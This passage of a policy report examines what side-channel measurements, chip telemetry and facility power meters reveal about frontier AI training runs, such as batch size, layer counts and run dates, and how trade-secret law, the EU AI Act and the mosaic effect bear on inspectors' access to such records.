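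Weights would be even harder to recover during training, because the optimizer changes them at every step. In the Llama 3 405B run, each chip processed only 16 sequences before its weights changed. An observer would also have to know each layer's inputs, which are the operator's private training text for the first layer and the results of earlier calculations for later layers. Fine-tuned models may be more exposed. Horvath and colleagues point out that developers often adapt a public model by changing only a small set of weights, so an observer would have far fewer to recover.

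Side channels can also expose the data a model processes. Batina and colleagues could recover a network's inputs from a single recording when they already knew its weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) concerns the prompts and outputs of language models on small devices. During training, however, the weights are also secret, so an attacker couldn't start from them as Batina and colleagues did.

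### From one chip to a cluster

A frontier training run differs from these experiments in several ways, and researchers have studied only some of the differences.

| Difference | What researchers have tested | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of chips in step | Maia and colleagues isolated one card in a workstation with several | Whether anyone could isolate one chip among thousands doing the same job |
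| One model split over many chips | No test; Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas | Whether an observer could combine the parts |
| Shielding | Wood, glass and concrete walls | The effect of metal server cases and racks |
| Liquid cooling | No test | Whether it blocks a probe or alters the signal |
| Training | No test; the experiments used finished models | Whether an observer could separate forward and backward passes |
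| Unfamiliar architecture | New combinations of familiar layers | New types of layers and a developer's private software |

In principle, Maia and colleagues' $3 sensor should be fast enough to distinguish the operations inside a layer. A Llama training step lasted about 6.2 seconds, during which each chip took 16 sequences forward and backward through about eight layers. The backward pass involves twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the forward pass of one sequence through one layer took about 16 milliseconds. The sensor would take about 760 readings in that time.

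Even a clean recording from one chip would give a misleading picture of the model. An observer might correctly count eight layers on that chip, but Llama has 126 in total. If the observer also knew from traffic records that there were 16 pipeline stages, they could multiply the two numbers and get 128, close to the true count.

The estimate of layer width would be further off. With eight-way tensor parallelism, each chip performed an eighth of the arithmetic in a layer. An observer who mistook this share for the whole layer's arithmetic would estimate a width of about 5,800 instead of 16,384. They could correct the error if they knew how many chips shared the layer.

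It is hard to predict whether thousands of chips running in step would help or hinder an observer. Maia and colleagues could isolate one card's signal in a workstation if its power cable was more than 7 millimetres from the others. In servers like Meta's, eight chips share a board and have no separate cables. But the chips perform the same operations at about the same time, so their signals might add up to one stronger pattern on the server's power supply. Other servers work on different pipeline stages, and their patterns would probably blur together in a reading of a whole row. Power supplies also smooth out rapid changes in current, which could hide short operations. *NVBleed* studied machines with up to eight linked chips, but it used software running on the machines rather than a physical sensor.

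Shielding mainly protects against distant antennas. Xiao and colleagues placed their antenna near an ordinary desktop computer, whereas data-centre chips sit inside metal cases in metal racks. Horvath and colleagues write that metal shielding would stop the leak at a distance, but they did not test this. Even without shielding, an antenna with a range of six metres would often have to be inside the building. A sensor inside the server, or on a cable leading out of it, would avoid much of this protection.

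Liquid cooling would probably have a similar effect, because the cold plate covers the chip and would get in the way of a probe. Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the heat sink from an RTX 4090 without suitable cooling equipment could easily damage the card, and a data-centre chip produces even more heat. There is no obvious reason why liquid cooling would protect a power cable.

Training adds operations that did not occur in the experiments, including the backward pass, the optimizer update and the exchange of gradients. Maia and colleagues suggest isolating the forward passes and ignoring the rest. They think training might even make reconstruction more accurate, because an observer could record the same layers many times. Llama's training had about a million steps, so an inspector with a permanent sensor could collect many recordings. But developers often run communication and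 computation at the same time. In Maia and colleagues' tests with finished models, accuracy fell below 50 per cent when unrelated work took up nearly half of the card's capacity. Overlapping communication might have a similar effect.

A frontier model's best protection may be that the attack needs training examples of the layer types and settings it has to recognize. Xiao and colleagues could reconstruct new networks made of known layers, but they expect difficulty with layer types or settings missing from the training examples. These experiments did not include mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3. A competitor could buy or rent the same chips and record its own examples, but it could not easily obtain the operator's private software. The operator would lose this advantage if it published the software or an engineer leaked it.

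Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) observe in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that new types of AI hardware reach the market before anyone fully understands their side channels. They also note that variable input sizes, mixed number formats, compiler optimisations and hardware scheduling add noise to the signals. The consumer cards in the ModelSpy tests are a poor substitute for the chips in a frontier cluster, so a failure to reconstruct a model on those cards would not prove that the cluster is safe.

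Operators can hide the signals, but this takes computing power. When Maia and colleagues added operations whose results the network never used, their own method failed to find the correct architecture. The extra operations slowed the network, and the delay grew with their number and size. The researchers also ran a demanding program in the background, which completely distorted the signal but used more electricity. In a cluster of 16,384 chips, spending 5 per cent of the computing time on dummy work would use the equivalent of about 820 chips. If an inspector used the same power readings to estimate training compute, the dummy work would also make the run look larger than it was.

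## What do routine counters and power meters reveal about a training run?

Researchers need fast sensors close to a chip to reconstruct a model's layers. An inspector is more likely to get slower readings, such as each chip's power and temperature once a second, or the output of a meter on the building's power supply. These readings can show that chips are training a model. They also show how long each training step takes, and from that the inspector can calculate the number of parameters multiplied by the batch size. They are much less useful for working out the design of an unfamiliar model.

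### Detecting training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters that NVIDIA chips already provide. These cover power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the chip and its memory are, and data sent to and from the rest of the server. Rahman and Tajdari read them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Some runs trained models, some used finished models, and others did unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

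Their software was 98.2 per cent accurate at telling whether a chip was training. It mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99 per cent accurate on undisguised work, so an inspector might not need examples from the operator's exact type of chip. However, the experiments used at most eight chips in one server.

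The operator's own software normally reads these counters, so an inspector would need protection against false values. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 open-weight language models, in training and in use, and of 25 other workloads. Their software sorted the traces into training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

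Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one meter could monitor a whole facility, which would take less equipment than a probe on every chip. They simulated a data centre whose operator claimed to be serving a finished model to users but might instead be running a large training job. Small training jobs ran in the background whether or not the claim was true. Given five minutes of readings, their software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

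At that rate, a facility that never ran a large training job would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined evidence from successive five-minute periods, which reduced false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days. These figures depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its training part uses published measurements, but the researchers built the serving part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings.

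In all three studies, disguising training made it harder to detect, usually at some cost in speed or efficiency.

### Why training is visible

During training, chips draw more power in the forward and backward passes and less while they exchange gradients, in a regular cycle. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, computation takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and power falls by about 30 per cent during communication. Thousands of chips go through the cycle together, so a meter for the whole building can detect it. A facility serving users has no such regular cycle, because requests start and finish at different times.

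The length of the cycle varies during a run. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheating chip or a congested link can slow the whole job for anything from seconds to hours. Software that looked for a single fixed rate detected 98 per cent of the simulated runs when the rate was steady, but only 59 per cent when it drifted slightly. The researchers adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow the rate as it changes.

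Kimpson and colleagues' results do not directly apply to a run like Llama 3 405B, because their software searched for cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds and a Llama step lasted about 6.2 seconds. Meta's later runs across several buildings had steps of about 20 seconds. An inspector could search for slower cycles by analysing longer stretches of data, but the researchers did not test this.

On a single chip, the clearest sign of training is the optimizer update. The update changes every parameter but needs little arithmetic, so the chip spends most of that step moving data to and from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a short, deep dip in the current during this step when they fine-tuned models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each on one chip.

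The dip would probably be much shorter in a large cluster. Meta divided Llama's optimizer data among all 16,384 chips, so each chip updated only about 25 million parameters. A building-wide meter would be more likely to detect the communication before and after the update than the update itself.

Average power is a less reliable sign than these changes over time. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as running a finished model on the same amount of text, but a finished model can also keep a chip very busy. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running finished models and found that 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training.

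A facility can also show a regular cycle when it isn't training. An operator that runs a finished model on a large collection of documents may repeat the same work in the same rhythm. On one A100 chip, the power-management system itself produced an oscillation with a period of two to three seconds. An innocent operator that triggered an alarm might have to disclose more about its jobs to explain it.

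### From step time to batch size

An inspector who can detect the training cycle can also time it. In five minutes, the Llama run would have completed about 48 steps, so counting them would give the average step time to within about 2 per cent. The rule of thumb for training compute then gives:

step time × cluster speed ≈ 6 × N × B

Here N is the number of parameters and B is the number of tokens per batch. The cluster speed is the number of chips multiplied by the speed each one achieves. For Llama, the left side comes to 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and dividing by six gives N × B ≈ 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

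The step time does not reveal N or B separately. On the same cluster, all of these combinations would give steps of 6.2 seconds:

| Tokens per batch | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 4.2 million | 1.6 trillion |
| 8.4 million | 807 billion |
| 16.8 million | 404 billion |
| 33.6 million | 202 billion |
| 67.1 million | 101 billion |

An observer who knows either the number of parameters or the batch size can calculate the other. Meta put the number of parameters in the model's name, and dividing 6.8 × 10¹⁸ by 405 billion gives a batch of about 16.7 million tokens, close to the true figure of 16.8 million. A company that kept its model's size secret would be better protected, but only until the size leaked or an observer estimated it from gradient traffic.

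The close match for Llama is partly circular, because the 6.2 seconds comes from the same rule of thumb. NVIDIA's fuller count of the arithmetic gives a step of 6.8 seconds. An observer who measured 6.8 seconds and applied the rule of thumb would estimate 18.3 million tokens, which is 9 per cent too many.

The observer would also have to guess the speed of the chips. The counter for how busy a chip is does not help much, because it measures how often the chip is doing anything, not how close it comes to its peak speed. Assuming the chips run at 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed gives a batch of 12.4 to 20.7 million tokens. Developers often use powers of two, as with BLOOM (2²² tokens) and Llama (2²⁴), and the only power of two in that range is 2²⁴, or 16.8 million.

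As with estimates from job logs, N counts only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, and recalculating intermediate results can make the estimate of N × B a third too large.

Changes in batch size are easier to detect than the batch size itself, because the model's size, N, stays the same during a run. If Meta had used all 16,384 chips at the same speed from the start, each step would have taken about 3.1 seconds until the run reached 2.87 trillion tokens, after about 12 days. Meta then doubled the batch, which would have doubled the step time to 6.2 seconds. An observer could infer the doubling without knowing N. However, Meta also added chips during training, and if it doubled their number at the same time as the batch, the step time would have stayed the same and the observer could have missed the change.

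### Pauses, restarts and the length of a run

The jumps in power when all the chips pause for a checkpoint can reveal how often the operator saves its work. Two of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari used measure data moving between a chip and the rest of its server, which is usually how checkpoint data leaves the chip. By adding up these transfers across all the chips, an observer might be able to estimate the size of the checkpoint, which is a small multiple of the model's size. But with one reading a second, the observer could miss much of a short burst.

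Restarts cause longer drops in power, so anyone with a power meter could work out the failure rate, and from that roughly how many chips there are, even if the operator withheld its job log.

If the step time changes after a restart, the engineers may have altered the batch size, the number of chips or the way the chips divide the model. If it stays the same, they may simply have replaced a broken part. But new training data or a different learning rate would also leave the step time unchanged, so the readings would not reveal some of the decisions a competitor would most like to know about.

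Dividing the length of a run by the time per step gives the number of steps. At the pace of the main configuration, Llama would have taken about 67 days, which at 6.2 seconds per step is roughly 930,000 steps. The step count does not help to separate N from B, because it only shows how many times the same product recurs. But an observer who already knew that each batch had 16.7 million tokens could multiply that by the number of steps to get about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which is the correct total.

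Later stages of training may also be visible. Meta lengthened Llama's context window in six stages. Relating tokens to one another takes more arithmetic in longer texts, so if the number of tokens per batch stayed the same, each training step should have taken longer after each increase. An observer could then date the increases and estimate how close training was to completion.

Even an ordinary electricity meter that records one value every 15 minutes would show roughly when a large run began and ended. A rival could use these dates to guess when the company might release its next model, or notice that a run had stopped surprisingly early.

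### Are these counters "privacy-preserving"?

Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as "privacy-preserving" because the readings give no access to the model's weights, training data or hyperparameters. The counters don't record any of these, but an observer who knows the model's size and the number of chips can estimate one hyperparameter, batch size, from the step time. The researchers tested how well the counters detect training, but not what else someone could infer from them.

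The design of their software suggests that the counters contain information about particular models. When the software distinguishes training from the use of a finished model, it ignores the absolute levels of power and memory use. The researchers say this is partly to keep it from overfitting to the models in its training examples, which would hardly be a concern if the levels were similar for every model.

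*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also provides direct evidence that similar counters can be used to identify a model. It published readings from 3,430 training jobs on a research cluster. The jobs covered 26 variants from ten families of neural networks, including the language model BERT and the image classifier ResNet. Tang and colleagues took one minute of readings from the middle of each job and reduced them to 28 numbers describing how seven counters varied together. Software identified the variant from these numbers alone with 93 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was only 82 per cent with readings from the first minute of each job, possibly because many jobs start by loading data in a similar way.

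Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy to over 95 per cent by using readings from the whole job. Their counters overlap heavily with Rahman and Tajdari's and include power, temperature and memory use. However, they appear to have split the data by chip and not by job, so the training and test sets could contain readings from different chips working on the same job, which would make the test easier.

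*InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) is a less direct comparison, but its main result is more striking. It used a profiler, a tool that programmers use to find out why their software is slow. The profiler lists the small programs, called kernels, that a chip runs for each operation, how often they run and how long they take. Different types and sizes of layer use different kernels, so the list is a good fingerprint of a model. *InferNet* covered 90 architectures and, in its main test on 60 of them, identified every model correctly.

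A profiler's list of kernels is much more detailed than a power or temperature reading. When Anwar and colleagues used only clock speeds, power and temperature, the best accuracy fell to 61 per cent. That is still far better than the roughly 2 per cent expected from random guessing, even though the software had only summary figures, such as averages and maximums, and no record of how the readings changed over time. The researchers suspect that some of these readings reflect conditions on the machine more than the model's architecture.

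| Study | Readings | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Seven counters during training | 26 variants in ten families | Over 95% |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Power and temperature of a finished model | Four families of language models | 89% on average |
| Anwar and colleagues | Full profiler summary of a finished model | 60 models | 100% |
| Anwar and colleagues | Only clocks, power and temperature | 60 models | 61% |

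These results show that the counters can help an observer identify a model or calculate one of its settings, even though they do not copy secrets. Calling them privacy-preserving without qualification is therefore misleading. An agreement that let an inspector read power and temperature would expose much less than one that let the inspector use a profiler.

### Recognising a model and reconstructing one

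All the systems in the table can recognise only models they have already encountered. Given readings from Llama 3 405B before its release, they could only have returned another model's name. Chaudhuri and colleagues, for example, report perfect accuracy in identifying the number of layers in a family of public models that had only two members, with 12 and 24 layers.

Recognition also works less well when the observer's hardware or software differs from the operator's. When Anwar and colleagues trained InferNet on one type of chip and tested it on another, its best accuracy fell from 100 per cent to between 71 and 75 per cent. Training it with one common software library and testing it with another reduced accuracy to between 58 and 64 per cent. Training on examples from both libraries restored perfect accuracy, but a competitor could not easily get examples from an operator's private software.

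Slow counters average away the details an observer would need to reconstruct an unknown design. During the Llama run, each chip made about 41 passes through a layer every second. A counter read once a second would combine them into one value, so an observer could not separate the layers or measure their width.

The memory counter would not reveal the model's size either. Llama's parameters took up only about 6 of the 80 gigabytes on each chip, and much of the rest was available for gradients, optimizer data and intermediate results. A high reading could mean a large model, a large batch or software that had reserved more memory than it needed.

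Recognition could still expose a secret if the operator's model is not entirely new. Many developers start from an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which usually leaves the number and width of the layers unchanged. A competitor can download the same open models, record them on similar chips and compare the readings. In one test, InferNet used the profiler's list of kernels to identify all the image classifiers, even after the researchers had replaced the classifiers' final layers and retrained them. If a company presented its model as its own design, the readings might show which public model it had started from.

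## Which of these facts are still secret, and what are they worth?

An operator loses nothing when an inspector infers a fact that the operator has already published. This applies to nearly everything in the Llama 3 405B example, since Meta published the figures. Other developers keep the equivalent facts about their own models secret, though regulators can now demand some of them in confidence.

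### What some developers publish

Releasing a model's weights also reveals its architecture, because users need the number and size of the layers to run the model. Many developers also publish a report on how they trained it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of which process any one token. It has 61 layers with a width of 7,168, and each layer has 384 experts to choose from. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, with batches of up to 94.4 million tokens and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. By the rule of thumb, this took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of Llama's compute. Step times alone would have revealed only the product of active parameters and batch size.

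DeepSeek also reports that going back to an earlier checkpoint did not stop the loss spikes from recurring. Its engineers linked the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which token routing seemed to make worse. One remedy was to update the routing out of step with the rest of the model.

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives similar figures for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI: 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Outsiders use such figures. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers, calculates that with the 16 pipeline stages, 16-way expert parallelism and 67-million-token batch of the later Kimi K2 Thinking, one part of the optimizer update would take about 2 per cent of training time under favourable assumptions.

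Some reports also cover schedules and failures. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* gives a training timeline of about 70 days on 512 chips, or 860,000 chip-hours, the main thing an inspector would learn from a job log. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes a failure in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever earns a high score is strengthened. When the developers applied their recipe for mathematics to their smallest model, its outputs lost their variety, so they switched to alternating between mathematics and coding.

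Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally do not publish such details about their leading models, so a rival who knows how DeepSeek built its model still has to guess at OpenAI's methods.

### What regulators can already demand

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what developers of general-purpose models must document, including the architecture, number of parameters, training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use. Developers must also describe where the training data came from and how they filtered it, and explain their main design choices and the reasons for them. Of the seven kinds of record an inspector might see, only a training logbook normally contains such reasons.

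Developers keep this file themselves and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Some open-source models are exempt from parts of the duty. Developers must also give the architecture and number of parameters to companies that build products on the model, under a separate annex published by the European Commission.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of their enforcement. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

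*Article 78* of the EU AI Act protects the information authorities receive, including trade secrets and source code. The authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Under *Article 113*, this rule has applied since August 2025.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because the Act does not define "strictly necessary" and a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming confidentiality. This was a prediction about how companies would behave, made a year before enforcement began. If it proves correct, some facts that developers are legally required to give regulators will stay secret in practice.

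California requires much less technical detail. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Llama 3 405B would fall below that threshold. For each new model, a developer must publish facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require them to disclose the architecture, the number of parameters or the training time.

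A developer may redact these public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months by default. The public cannot obtain these summaries through the state's public-records law.

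Neither law gives a regulator a view of training in progress, which an inspector at a data centre would have. The EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. An inspector checking a compute cap could learn about a model months before its developer had to give anyone the documentation.

| Fact | Public for some models? | In the EU documentation? | Records most likely to reveal it |
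|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Yes | Yes | Gradient traffic |
| Layers and width | Yes | Yes | Pipeline and gradient traffic together |
| Compute and training time | Yes | Yes | Job log |
| Parallelism strategy | Yes | Perhaps, as a design choice | Network flows |
| Batch size | Yes | Perhaps, as a design choice | Network flows, or step time if the model's size is known |
| Learning rate | Yes | Perhaps, as a design choice | Training logbook |
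| Failed experiments | A few | Not listed | Training logbook |
| Training data | Often only in outline | Type, origin and filtering | Training logbook, in part |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and rewards | In part | The model's aims, but no list of tasks | Training logbook, if any |
| Research direction | Rarely | Not listed | Job log |

### What the records leave out

Developers guard the facts in the lower rows most closely, and hardware records contain little about them apart from research direction. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the learning rate to two significant figures but describes the training data only in broad terms, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. DeepSeek may consider its data more valuable than its architecture, but it may also want to avoid copyright claims, so the lack of detail is only weak evidence of the data's value.

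Moonshot's latest model is a better example of how much the records can miss. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot says it used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis expected the new model to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on its index from 12 points to 3.

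An inspector who knew K3's exact architecture would have learned almost nothing from it about why K3.1 Pro was better. The job log would have shown the extra chip-hours, which would be useful to a rival deciding how to allocate its own compute, but not the tasks or how Moonshot scored the answers.

The records might still reveal how a developer organises this stage. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained a single model to imitate them all. *Kimi K3*, a set of outside research notes on Moonshot's technical report, describes a similar method with nine specialists. A job log could show this as a group of similar jobs followed by one that combined the results, so a rival might be able to count the specialists without knowing what each one did.

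Some advantages would be hard to copy even with full records. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. A rival that learned of the method would still need users to supply that feedback.

Free text is the exception, so an operator has much more reason to withhold a training logbook than a chip count.

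### How a rival could benefit

A rival could learn which designs work at scale without paying to test them. A.X K2 has 64 attention heads partly because of a finding that Moonshot had published, and it has the same number of layers and the same width as DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek trained V4 with the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot had used on a trillion-parameter model the year before. These developers copied from publications, so the examples show that such knowledge is useful, but not that anyone could have extracted it from hardware records.

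The name of a technique can also be worth much less than the details. Moonshot had to modify Muon to keep training stable, and then completed Kimi K2's run without a loss spike. Marin tried to rescue a run with Muon and failed. A rival who learned only that Moonshot used Muon could have run into the instability that Moonshot had to fix.

Knowing which experiments failed could save a rival more compute than knowing which succeeded. Meta AI estimates that experiments can take ten times as many resources as the final run. Llama's main run took about 26 million chip-hours, so experiments at that ratio would take about 260 million. A rival with a similar research programme that avoided 5 per cent of its experiments would save about 13 million chip-hours, half as many as the final run used. The 5 per cent is an illustrative figure, and the rival would need logbooks to achieve it.

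The dates of a run could help a rival time its own releases. A rival that used power-meter readings to spot the start of a run as long as Llama's would have at least two months' warning, enough time to bring forward a launch or cut prices.

Xiao and colleagues, who reconstructed models from radio emissions, are more concerned about attacks on the finished model. An attacker who knows a model's architecture can train a substitute with the same design and practise attacks on it. The closer the substitute is to the original, the more likely it is that inputs that fool one will also fool the other. Their main example is a sticker that makes a self-driving car misread a road sign. They add that a good substitute helps an attacker copy what a model does, or find out whether a particular person's data was in its training set.

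This argument is strongest for small specialised models whose owners keep the design secret. Attackers can already practise on many open-weight language models, so an inspector who learned only the layer width of a closed one would give them little extra help. The risk is more serious if the inspected company has fine-tuned a public model and the readings identify which one, because the attacker could then download a model closely related to the target.

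### How long an advantage lasts

Architectures spread quickly among the developers who publish them. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, compares ten that appeared in January and February 2026. Many now resemble one another. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts how many layers use the compute-intensive form of attention, which lets a model look back at any part of the text. The median share among seven models from 2026 was a quarter. Kimi K3, which the paper added after registering its analysis, has 24 such layers out of 93, or 26 per cent. Anyone could have guessed that ratio fairly well without inspecting a data centre. But closed models might differ, and a secret design that departed from the common one would be the most valuable to discover.

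The time open-weight models take to match closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Llama 3 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

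The true lead is probably longer. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The measured lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks from after DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions.

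These figures measure how long it takes to match a result, and a secret could last longer or shorter than that. A rival can reach the same score with a different technique and never discover the original, or it can know the technique but lack the chips to use it.

Some of the catching up may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. 佘 reports that American agencies and AI companies have accused Chinese developers of relying on it, and that Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own architecture and denies copying existing models. To the extent that distillation works, rivals can gain from a company's methods by using its public product, so an inspection would add less to what they could learn.

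How long a secret stays valuable also depends on what it reveals. Start and end dates lose most of their value when the model comes out. A parameter count stays interesting until a successor replaces the model, and a negative result stays useful as long as others might try the same idea. Even a short-lived secret can be valuable, because a few months' lead can be worth a great deal to a company that sells access to the best model or to a state that wants a military advantage.

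### Who receives the information

A trade secret loses its legal protection if its owner stops protecting it. According to intellectual-property commentary published by Mondaq, trade secrets need no registration but keep their value only while they stay secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, the information must not be generally known or easy to obtain in the field, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. American federal law has a similar test.

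A company can give a secret to a government without losing this protection, but that depends on the terms. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that a company could reasonably expect confidentiality only for data it had submitted while the law guaranteed it. An operator should therefore share only the records it has to, mark them as confidential, and make sure the recipient has a duty of confidence before handing them over.

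That duty should cover conclusions as well as records. The EU directive generally allows people to work out a secret by studying something they lawfully possess, unless they have a legal duty not to. If an agreement protected only the files, an inspector who calculated a layer width from lawfully supplied traffic records could argue that nobody had disclosed the width.

An operator can rely on laws and courts when it deals with a domestic regulator, which may already be entitled to know the model's size and compute. The main risks are hacking, careless staff and onward sharing. Under SB 53, for example, California can pass reports of critical safety incidents to the federal government, although it must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. The EU's AI Office is a foreign regulator for an American or Chinese company, but the same law binds the Office. The Commission, which the Office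 is part of, has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

An international body would need equivalent rules, and an operator might have no court in which to enforce them. Article 78 offers a partial model, since it lets the EU share confidential information with regulators in other countries only if they have agreed to protect it adequately. But the staff of an international body would come from its member states, which might include a rival. An inspector could easily remember a single number such as 16,384 after the file containing it was deleted.

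A rival state's inspector is the most difficult case, because the state may want the information for its own companies or armed forces. The operator could have little confidence of winning a lawsuit against that state in the state's own courts, and a competitor would still know the design even if a court elsewhere ruled for the operator. If the secret became generally known, the operator could also lose its legal protection against everyone else. The operator would have to assume that whatever the inspector learned would reach its competitors, and judge each record by what the rival state could infer from it.

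## How do small disclosures add up over repeated inspections?

An operator that judges each record separately can underestimate how much it is disclosing, because a rival can combine records that reveal little individually. Lawyers and intelligence agencies call this the mosaic effect. In the Llama 3 405B example, an observer with a job log, a step time and a traffic record could work out the batch size and the number of training tokens, although no single record is enough to work out either. Repeated inspections make the problem worse by giving the observer more records to combine and more chances to measure the same value.

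### The mosaic effect in US secrecy law

American courts have long applied this idea to the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see government records. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which concerned MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on brainwashing and interrogation. The people suing the CIA wanted the names of the researchers and their institutions, and the court let the agency withhold both. Someone who knew the project could often work out who had done the research from the institution's name, even though the name alone may seem harmless.

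The court quoted an earlier ruling that a piece of data may help someone interpret other pieces "even when the individual piece is not of obvious importance in itself". It also held that judges owed great deference to the CIA's director, who, unlike them, knew the whole picture.

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains a similar rule for classified information. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that meets the standards for classification and that the items do not reveal individually. A text on classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists criticises this practice and recommends classifying the particular items that reveal the secret, since an adversary who can obtain all the items can assemble the same collection. An AI operator that followed this advice would guard the number of parameters most closely,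 because many other calculations depend on it.

Under the White House's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), agencies must also consider, before they release a dataset, what someone could learn by combining it with other available information.

The legal scholar David Pozen examined the court cases in a 2005 Yale Law Journal article, "The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act". In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts*, he accepted that harmless facts can become dangerous in combination, but objected that the argument "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything". A government can say that some unknown adversary might use a record in some unknown way, and the person asking for the record has almost no way to prove otherwise.

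Pozen knew of only one freedom-of-information case that the government had lost on this argument. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on a type of FBI search warrant, and the court did its own analysis and ordered the statistics released. In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) found that courts upheld claims to withhold classified information 76.2 per cent of the time despite substandard submissions from the government, and that the quality of the submission did not significantly affect the result.

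An AI operator could misuse the argument in the same way and refuse to hand over any records, which would leave too many chip-hours unexplained for compute accounting to work. But an operator's claim is easier to test than an intelligence agency's, because the operator can name the secret, list the other facts a rival would need, and show the calculation that connects them. If it cannot show that calculation, its case for withholding the record is weak.

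But the calculation would also be sensitive. The Supreme Court noted in *CIA v. Sims* that merely explaining why information must stay secret can tell a foreign intelligence agency something valuable. The operator would therefore need to present its case to an expert both sides trusted rather than to the inspector.

### Combining three records

Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and B the number of tokens per batch. For the 54 days of the Llama run, an observer could obtain three results:

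- N × D ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁴, from the chip-hours in the job log
- N × B ≈ 6.8 × 10¹⁸, from a step time of 6.2 seconds
- N ≈ 405 billion, from the gradient traffic

Dividing the first result by N gives 12.6 trillion tokens, and dividing the second by N gives 16.7 million tokens per batch, close to the true 16.8 million. Dividing D by B gives about 750,000 steps.

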